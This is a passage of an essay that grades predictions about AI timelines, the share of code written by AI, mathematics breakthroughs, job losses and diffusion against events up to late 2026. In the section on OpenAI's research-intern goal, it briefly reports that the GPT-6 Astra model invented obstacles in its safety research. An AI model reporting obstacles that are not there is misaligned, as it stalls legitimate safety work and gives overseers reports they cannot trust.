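Kokotajlo's team combined several methods in November, and most of them predicted a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main model and some of the simpler ones start from METR's estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought the revision went in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He was also puzzled by the surprise, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, as he notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

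Google's evidence is harder to fit into the story. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment. But that same month, the co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted by The Random Archivist in *2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build its successors. On 29 November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

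The October report deserves more weight than the interviews because it includes measurements and the executives gave none. Kavukcuoglu may also have been counting any help from AI, even help that didn't change the overall pace. AI was writing most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, but only Anthropic's index showed a clear acceleration, so automating code doesn't seem to be enough to start the feedback loop in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI must also become good at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Most of the evidence that could show whether this has begun at Anthropic is in the part of METR's report that the public can't read.

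## Essays and promises by the heads of AI companies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, can read the parts of METR's report that his company redacted. Like Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, he sees his company's models months before the public does. All three also raise money from investors who need to believe that those models will soon be worth a great deal. Their forecasts could therefore be better or worse than an outsider's, and the dates for several have now arrived.

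### Three essays

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has the same title as the critical account of Kurzweil's ideas. He describes what "powerful AI" could do in its first five to ten years. He prefers this term to AGI and uses it for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He writes that powerful AI might arrive "as early as 2026, though there are also ways it could take much longer", then sets the question of timing aside.

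Amodei's main estimate is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and his estimate assumes that AI would make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and often have to follow one another. A writer for the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge accepted most of this, assuming that powerful AI exists, but pointed out that Amodei gives no steps for reaching it.

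In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman makes a bolder claim about the present, that "the takeoff has started". He also writes that humanity is close to superintelligence, which he doesn't define. His forecast for the 2030s is vaguer and would be hard to prove wrong, because he writes that the decade "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways but will probably be wildly different in other very important ways.

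In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, subtitled *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*. He wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away, although it could also ...". He presented this as repeating his 2024 essay, but that essay had named 2026, and fifteen months later he still put powerful AI at least a year or two away. He also wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successors without help. Both windows run to January 2028, so both claims are still open.

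He gave odds for a similar forecast in March 2025, in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, able to do any remote work, in two, three or "maybe four years", and put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". A 75% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.06 if such models exist by March 2029 and 0.56 if they don't.

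### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his best-known short-term forecast in the same interview. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" in which AI wrote "essentially all of the code". The deadline for the first claim was September 2025, and the deadline for the second, which he qualified with "may", was March 2026.

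He didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it did on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff and put the share at about half of the lines that employees merged into shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if every useful script was counted, including those that people ran once and threw away.

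Anthropic's figure then rose quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products by January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%" that month. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* reported that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave a lower figure of "90%-plus" in about May. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives much the same figure for September. The filing is the most trustworthy of these sources because investors can sue a company over false statements in its filings. At Anthropic, then, the forecast came true between four and eight months late.

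Outside Anthropic the shares are much lower:

| Code counted | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| New code, in a survey of developers by the toolmaker JetBrains | 2026 | 47% |
| Merged code at more than 500 organisations, by developers' own estimates | Early 2026 | About 30% |
| Recent public pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub that show signs of an AI agent | December 2026 | 17.8% |
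| Changes to widely used open-source packages that disclose AI involvement | July 2026 | 5.3% |

Google's figure comes from its chief executive. It was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports the JetBrains survey. DX (2026), which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, collected the estimates from 500 organisations. The last two rows are minimums, because Amplifying (2026) and Nesbitt (2026) could count only AI use that leaves a visible trace. Nesbitt's figure was 0.48% a year earlier.

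Nobody has measured the share of code written by AI across the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The surveys count different things. One survey it cites found an average of 42% for 2025, but included code that AI had only "significantly assisted". Fifteen months after the deadline, no broad measure comes near 90%. Growth may also have been slower than the headlines suggest, since Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts AI-assisted coding in the United States at nearly 30% by the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke.

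The forecast therefore came true late at Anthropic and was badly wrong for the industry. It is most naturally read as a forecast about the industry, because Amodei was answering a question about employment in general and put no limit on "the code". When The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction after six months, Claude gave it an F. But Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the forecast by someone who had expected to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in making the matter sound too simple.

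Even at Anthropic, AI that writes 90% of the code does much less than 90% of the work. Amodei acknowledged this in 2025, when he listed what programmers would still have to do, such as decide on the overall design and judge whether it was secure. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

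In January 2026 Amodei went further and said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. The twelve-month mark is a month away, and the industry will almost certainly miss it, since most code changes at Google still needed human help in October. He again said only "might", however, so a miss would not prove him wrong.

### New insights and a research intern

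In his essay, Altman wrote that 2025 had seen the arrival of agents that do "real cognitive work", which he thought had already happened. He predicted that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" and that robots able to do "tasks in the real world" may arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Thanks For the Memos* that these predictions were bold, apart from the "may" and the question of what counts as a novel insight or a real-world task.

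The forecast for 2026 came true by any reasonable standard, since AI systems proved several famous conjectures that autumn. Understanding AI reported in November that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof as correct. The systems also met the hardest version of the test. The forecast would have been too easy to deserve much credit if an insight had meant only a small improvement to a known method.

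In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI's target was to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. He admitted that the company might completely fail to meet it. "Intern" is also a loose standard.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can work for days at a time, roughly what a laboratory asks of an intern. But the model had also invented obstacles in its safety research. OpenAI probably reached its goal if the goal was only about ability, but it did not, at least for safety research, if a supervisor must also be able to trust the intern's reports.

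### Musk's dates for AGI

| Date | What Musk predicted | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years from now" | 2025 | Missed |
| May 2022 | AGI, most likely by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
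| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2025 | AGI at xAI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026 | 2026 or 2027 | Open |

Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists the first and third of these. Fortune (2022) covered the second, along with a $500,000 bet that critics offered against it. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter Than the Smartest Human* gives the wording from April 2024. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk also gave an earlier date in the same interview, "probably around the end of next year". Gizmodo (2025) compared his May 2024 promise with the one he made in December 2025, a few weeks before the earlier promise expired.

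"Smarter" is vague, and a generous grader might count an AI that proves theorems no mathematician could prove as smarter than any single human. But that would be true only in mathematics, and only in 2026. In 2025 no system came close to outdoing every person in every field. The four misses are also not fully independent, because three of them date from the same ten weeks. Musk's forecast for 2029, which is also Kurzweil's date, is his least exciting and has the best chance of being right.

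### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% "in the next one to five years", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. The forecast runs until May 2030. His wording has since loosened. In the 2026 essay he recalls predicting that AI "could displace" half of those jobs, but a footnote says "will disrupt". A job can be disrupted without being lost, for example if a junior analyst now spends her day checking an AI's work. A grader should hold him to the first version because, although it says "could", it includes an unemployment rate that anyone can look up.

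He accepts that earlier machines did not cause lasting unemployment. When a machine does 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and when it does everything, they find other work. He expects AI to be different because it is improving at most kinds of mental work at once. Someone who loses a first job in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI would be taking over entry-level work there too. Developers also train each new model on whatever the last one did badly, which removes the work that would otherwise be left for people.

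Herbert Simon expected comparative advantage to keep people in work. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times as productive as a person, even a tiny cost of dealing with people could make it not worthwhile, and that wages might be very low in any case. This is a good reply for AI far more capable than today's, but it has little bearing on the years before 2030.

The evidence from 2026 shows some harm to young workers but no general loss of jobs. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that hiring of young people into permanent jobs had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that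 AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian finding and the timing of the decline are both reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole gap elsewhere. Semafor mentions a Stanford analysis that found employment of young software developers has dropped 20% since peaking in late 2022. Amodei says AI could barely write a single line of code at that time, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has deepened it since.

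Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. But the count is a poor test of Amodei's warning, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses firms that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend. Those jobs hide some of the losses in the employment totals, but they don't help junior accountants.

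American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. It would have to rise by six percentage points in three and a half years to reach 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, by May 2030. The recession that began in December 2007 raised it by five points in less than two years. A low rate today therefore doesn't rule out such a rise, but the figures show no sign that one has begun.

Amodei had started to sound different by May 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He was speaking at an Anthropic event for the finance industry, whose firms are both customers and large employers of graduates.

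### Does a financial interest make the forecasts worse?

Amodei wrote in 2024 that it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you have already invested in. Critics have suspected him, Altman and Musk of doing so. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!) calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Electrek (2026) contrasted Musk's claims about AGI at Tesla with the company's second year of falling deliveries. Quartz read Amodei's essay on risk as a way to present Anthropic as the one company that voices its worries in public.

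A warning can also help sell a product, because an employer who hears that it will soon do the work of half the junior staff has a reason to buy it. But such warnings invite regulation and public anger, so an executive who cared only about money might well keep quiet.

If the three men's interests bias their predictions, their errors should lean in one direction, and they do. Every time one of them was clearly wrong, he had predicted something too early. Outsiders have erred in both directions. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave low odds to the mathematics gold medal that AI systems then won, and Kokotajlo's team gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up it found at Anthropic in November, but the same team's scenario for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred.

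Redwood Research's critic read Amodei's code forecast of "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten this by slightly more than one bit, which means giving the actual outcome a little over twice the probability. Amodei's 65% implies a 35% chance of a miss, so the critic's figure for a miss would have been about 70%. Their Brier scores would be 0.42 for Amodei and 0.09 for the critic. The critic had the advantage of estimating his own probability after the outcome was known. But he also wrote in the autumn of 2025 that Anthropic would probably need 9 to 15 months from the date of Amodei's forecast, and it needed between 10 and 14.

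His advantage may not last, because he estimated at the time that research engineering would be fully automated around 2032, and events since then have moved several forecasters towards Amodei's dates. Redwood Research was also more worried by Amodei's claim that the forecast had come true, when it hadn't, than by his optimism. Kurzweil made the same kind of mistake when he graded his predictions for 2009, although he had no AI company to finance, so vanity may explain such claims as much as the need to raise money does.

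Musk's forecasts are the strongest evidence against the idea that access to unreleased models makes someone a good forecaster. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029. He founded xAI in 2023, and by 2024 he had moved the date to 2025. GPT-4, which came out in between, also led many people with no stake in AI companies to shorten their forecasts, but few went as far. The forecast he made in 2020, before xAI existed, was nearly as bad.

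Amodei and Altman have predicted better than Musk under much the same incentives, and their accurate predictions are about what models can do. Amodei's prediction was off by months for his own company and by much more for other companies. He sees models early, so he knows what they can do, but not how fast a bank or an insurer will change the way it works. His warning about office jobs depends mostly on how fast such companies change, so he has little advantage over an outside economist in predicting job losses.

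## Predictions that AI would stall or change society slowly

Amodei, Altman and Musk erred by expecting too much too soon. Sceptics risk the opposite error. Some say the methods behind today's AI will stop improving well below human intelligence, while others say even very capable AI will take decades to change how people live and work.

AI can change society slowly even if its progress doesn't stall. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the slow-change view, published a guide to their theory in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view.

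### Marcus and LeCun on the limits of current methods

Gary Marcus, the critic who called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, published an essay in March 2022 titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Marcus argued that making the networks bigger would not make them reliable, and that researchers needed to combine them with older methods, such as logic, that follow explicit rules.

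Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts deep learning but objects to language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world works from richer data such as video.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | Not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | None | Wrong |
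| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | None | Wrong about AI's progress |
| LeCun, February 2023 | Language models are an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI | None | Open |
| LeCun, March 2023 | Errors build up in long answers, and only a major redesign can fix this | None | Wrong about current systems, unless they count as redesigned |
| Marcus, April 2024 | No AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
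| Marcus, December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | Open |

LeCun's table example failed quickly. He thought that no text stated something so obvious, but within about a year language models were answering such questions correctly, evidently because they had learned enough from indirect descriptions. That does not make text a good source of knowledge about the physical world, but LeCun's "never" was far too strong.

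His argument about errors is more interesting because it is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, which doesn't hold for current systems. Models that reason at length often backtrack after a mistake. If they can also run a program that checks their work, they can discard a bad step and try again, so extra length gives them more chances to get the answer right.

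LeCun could reply that reinforcement learning and outside checkers amount to the major redesign he allowed for. Dreyfus's statements about what a "digital computer" could not do left the same room for argument. Nobody can grade LeCun's "off-ramp" remark until human-level AI exists and people can see how much of the system is a language model.

Marcus's prediction of a "wall" is easier to judge, because by Epoch AI's measure progress sped up after April 2024. He deserves some credit for doubting that size alone would be enough, since the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The strongest mathematical systems also combine neural networks with proof checkers, which follow explicit rules, a combination he recommended. But the neural network still has to come up with the proof, and the checker only accepts or rejects it.

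Marcus did better when he disputed a specific prediction. Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged him to a bet, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus was right, and he had committed himself in advance.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether current methods have reached their limit, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found, and a computer can check the answer. In 2023, leading models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and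 solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to tell the best models apart.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing maths problems. The model had tried about 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), a success rate of roughly 9%. The successes took an average of three hours' worth of computing, mostly from a single prompt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that they included 90 of the top 500 problems in one ranking of all mathematics. Only 127 of the solutions came with computer-checkable code, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts.

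Later that month the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had thought a solution was probably not close. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers have to trust only the checker and the wording of the theorem, not Claude's reasoning. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) recounts that the organisations behind Lean and its main library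 declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. A physics student claimed to have found a fatal flaw, and people who regard AI progress as hype spread her claim widely, but the proof has held up. Others soon cut it to 76,000 lines.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors go uncorrected, an assumption that fits this work badly. If each of the 17 million lines had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody could fix, the whole proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being correct.

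A few famous successes could mislead, so a count is useful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematicians' papers had been resolved in six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in one year was four. Counterexamples, which some people consider AI's natural strength, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

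These results refute the claims that systems built on language models can only rearrange what people already know, or that they cannot keep a long argument consistent. Even cautious sceptical assessments soon became outdated. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By the end of November, that no longer described their ability to solve open problems. A journalist for Quanta Magazine (2026) who had expected AI to find a few niche uses in mathematics admitted that his intuition about exponential growth had been wrong.

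But mathematicians do more than solve problems that others have posed. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that "we still haven't solved math", because Astra was not building new branches of it. A mathematician writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026) gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors had to ask whether that was possible, and he doubts that current AI would have thought to ask.

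Other subjects also lack a proof checker. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI has mastered purely deductive fields first, while physics still needs experiments to choose between equally consistent theories. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. So a weaker version of the ceiling claim still holds, that AI advances much more slowly where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. The AI that ran a San Francisco shop at a loss fits this claim well.

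### Marcus's wager with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also made a bet that covers a wider range of abilities. His opponent, Miles Brundage, is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by that date:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
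- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
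- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. A task counts if judges decide that AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried.

Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. Those odds made sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

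Brundage's prospects have improved a great deal since then. To pass the last task, an AI must succeed on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, each relying only on results already in formal libraries. Axiom's agents did not take that test, but they translated a far longer and harder proof. For the discovery, Brundage can point to the results OpenAI got from a single prompt, if the judges count mathematics as science.

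If they accept both, and AI falls short on the books and screenplays, he needs all six remaining tasks. The programming task looks the hardest, because "reliably" is a high bar for models that still often fail at long tasks. Even with a 90% chance on each task, he would get all six only 53% of the time if the tasks were independent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a model good enough for one is probably good enough for others, but the bet is now close to even.

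A win for Marcus would not show that AI had stalled. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a system could fall short of eight simply because it does not write prize-winning books or films. Marcus set an easier target in an earlier list, which Fortune published in 2022 and which supported the bet he offered Musk about AGI by 2029. That list has tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen instead of the prizes. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030.

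### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor published their original essay two weeks after *AI 2027*. They divide technological progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. The legal review site Jotwell gives an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, using it to build a better research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

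They then divide diffusion into two stages. First, individuals learn to use the product, as when someone with no training builds a simple app. Narayanan calls this early adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. The second stage is adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. It is the slowest and least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

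The argument's key claim is that a better model doesn't remove these obstacles. If liability law prevents a hospital from letting software prescribe drugs, the same law applies to a better program. AI also tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, so the bottleneck remains. In some fields the gains cancel out, as when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more paperwork.

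Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating access to AI as diffusion. Sarma and colleagues took ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as a sign that AI might spread faster than electricity, but a year later the number had apparently only doubled. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. A majority of American doctors said they used AI in 2024, but for many that meant transcribing notes. The share of doctors who asked AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year.

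They have revised the theory in two places. They now accept that there is a real cause for the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast, which they had dismissed as an illusion. Internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and people must keep deciding whether to use it. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, makes that concession more important than it seemed at the time.

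The theory is hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor consider its core almost a tautology and decline to describe the world of 2035. But they firmly predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes both predictions but grants that their view of the labour market in 2035 is probably closer to right than wrong.

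The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford researchers found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs money, but many donors would deny that it was against their interests, so the result does not quite refute the prediction.

### How far AI has spread

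In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. A month before 2027 begins, the economic figures are mostly consistent with that prediction. More than a billion people use AI, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms were using it lightly or not at all. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. They still expect AI to have large effects eventually.

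Statistics show the construction of data centres more clearly than the use of AI, and people often confuse the two. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reported that in early 2026 some economists credited AI spending with 39% or even 92% of American growth in 2025, while Goldman Sachs put its contribution at "basically zero". The gap is mainly due to imports, because a chip made in Taiwan adds nothing to American output when a company in Texas buys it.

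Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, so the net effect on GDP was an increase of about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to 0.6%. The simulation leaves out any effect of AI on workers' productivity. Furman believes that AI has begun to make workers more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

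Driverless taxis show how long the later stages can take even when the technology works. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. By November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, or about one ride a year for every 13 Americans. By the company's own analysis, they have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet that month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

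Programming has changed much faster. AI already writes most of the new code at Google and Anthropic. A programmer can try a tool alone and see within minutes whether the code runs, so most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are missing. Mathematics is similar until a result is published, when the usual delays return. OpenAI's model found a way to multiply large tables of numbers in fewer steps than any earlier method. Such multiplication takes up most of the world's computing, but Mowshowitz reports that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

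The slow start is weaker evidence for the "normal technology" view than it seems, because people who expect AI to transform society quickly also predicted it. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had no economic growth from AI by 2026, and in *AI 2027* the decisive events take place inside one company. The two views' predictions differ only for later years. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others agreed to a bet that would help distinguish between the views, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). They win if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At the usual rate of about 2% a year, that rise would take about seven years. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so the bet is worth making if they think such growth has more than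 a 20% chance.

### Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, is sceptical about both what AI will be able to do and how fast it will spread. His predictions are unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave most events a year before which they would not happen, gave some a year by which they would, and labelled a few "not in my lifetime". *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review.

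When companies were promising fleets of robotaxis by about 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025. But he also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo has offered that for years, so on the ordinary meaning of the words he was wrong by most of a decade. Brooks stresses how often people have to help the cars remotely. That affects whether the business can make money, but the passenger still rides in a car with nobody at the wheel.

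He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counted large language models as fulfilling that prediction. The timing was excellent, but language models are themselves a product of deep learning, so a strict grader would give him half credit.

A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year favours a sceptic, because it fails only if the event comes early. Someone who put every date in 2100 would have a nearly perfect record for decades. Brooks's list deserves more credit than that because many of his dates were close, some also had a latest year, and he has been frank about his errors. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has one heading for what he nearly got wrong and another for what he missed eight years earlier.

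Brooks dropped the original tables in mid-2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) explains that few dated events were coming up and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will keep writing the yearly reviews, now with five predictions about the decade to 2036. One, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, is that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that the key measure will be how often humans have to intervene. Brooks calls the new predictions "directional", which will make them harder to mark wrong than the old ones, though they may be better predictions.

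## How professional forecasters and surveyed experts did

Kurzweil, Amodei, Brooks and the other authors each chose what to predict, so their records alone can't show whether someone else would have done better. Tournaments and surveys put the same questions to many people. The most useful tournament for this comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

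The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts had worked on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or disease. Participants argued in teams and mostly failed to change one another's minds.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers therefore awarded money mainly for persuading others, forecasting smaller events that might lead to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would answer.

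### What the tournament got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

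| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
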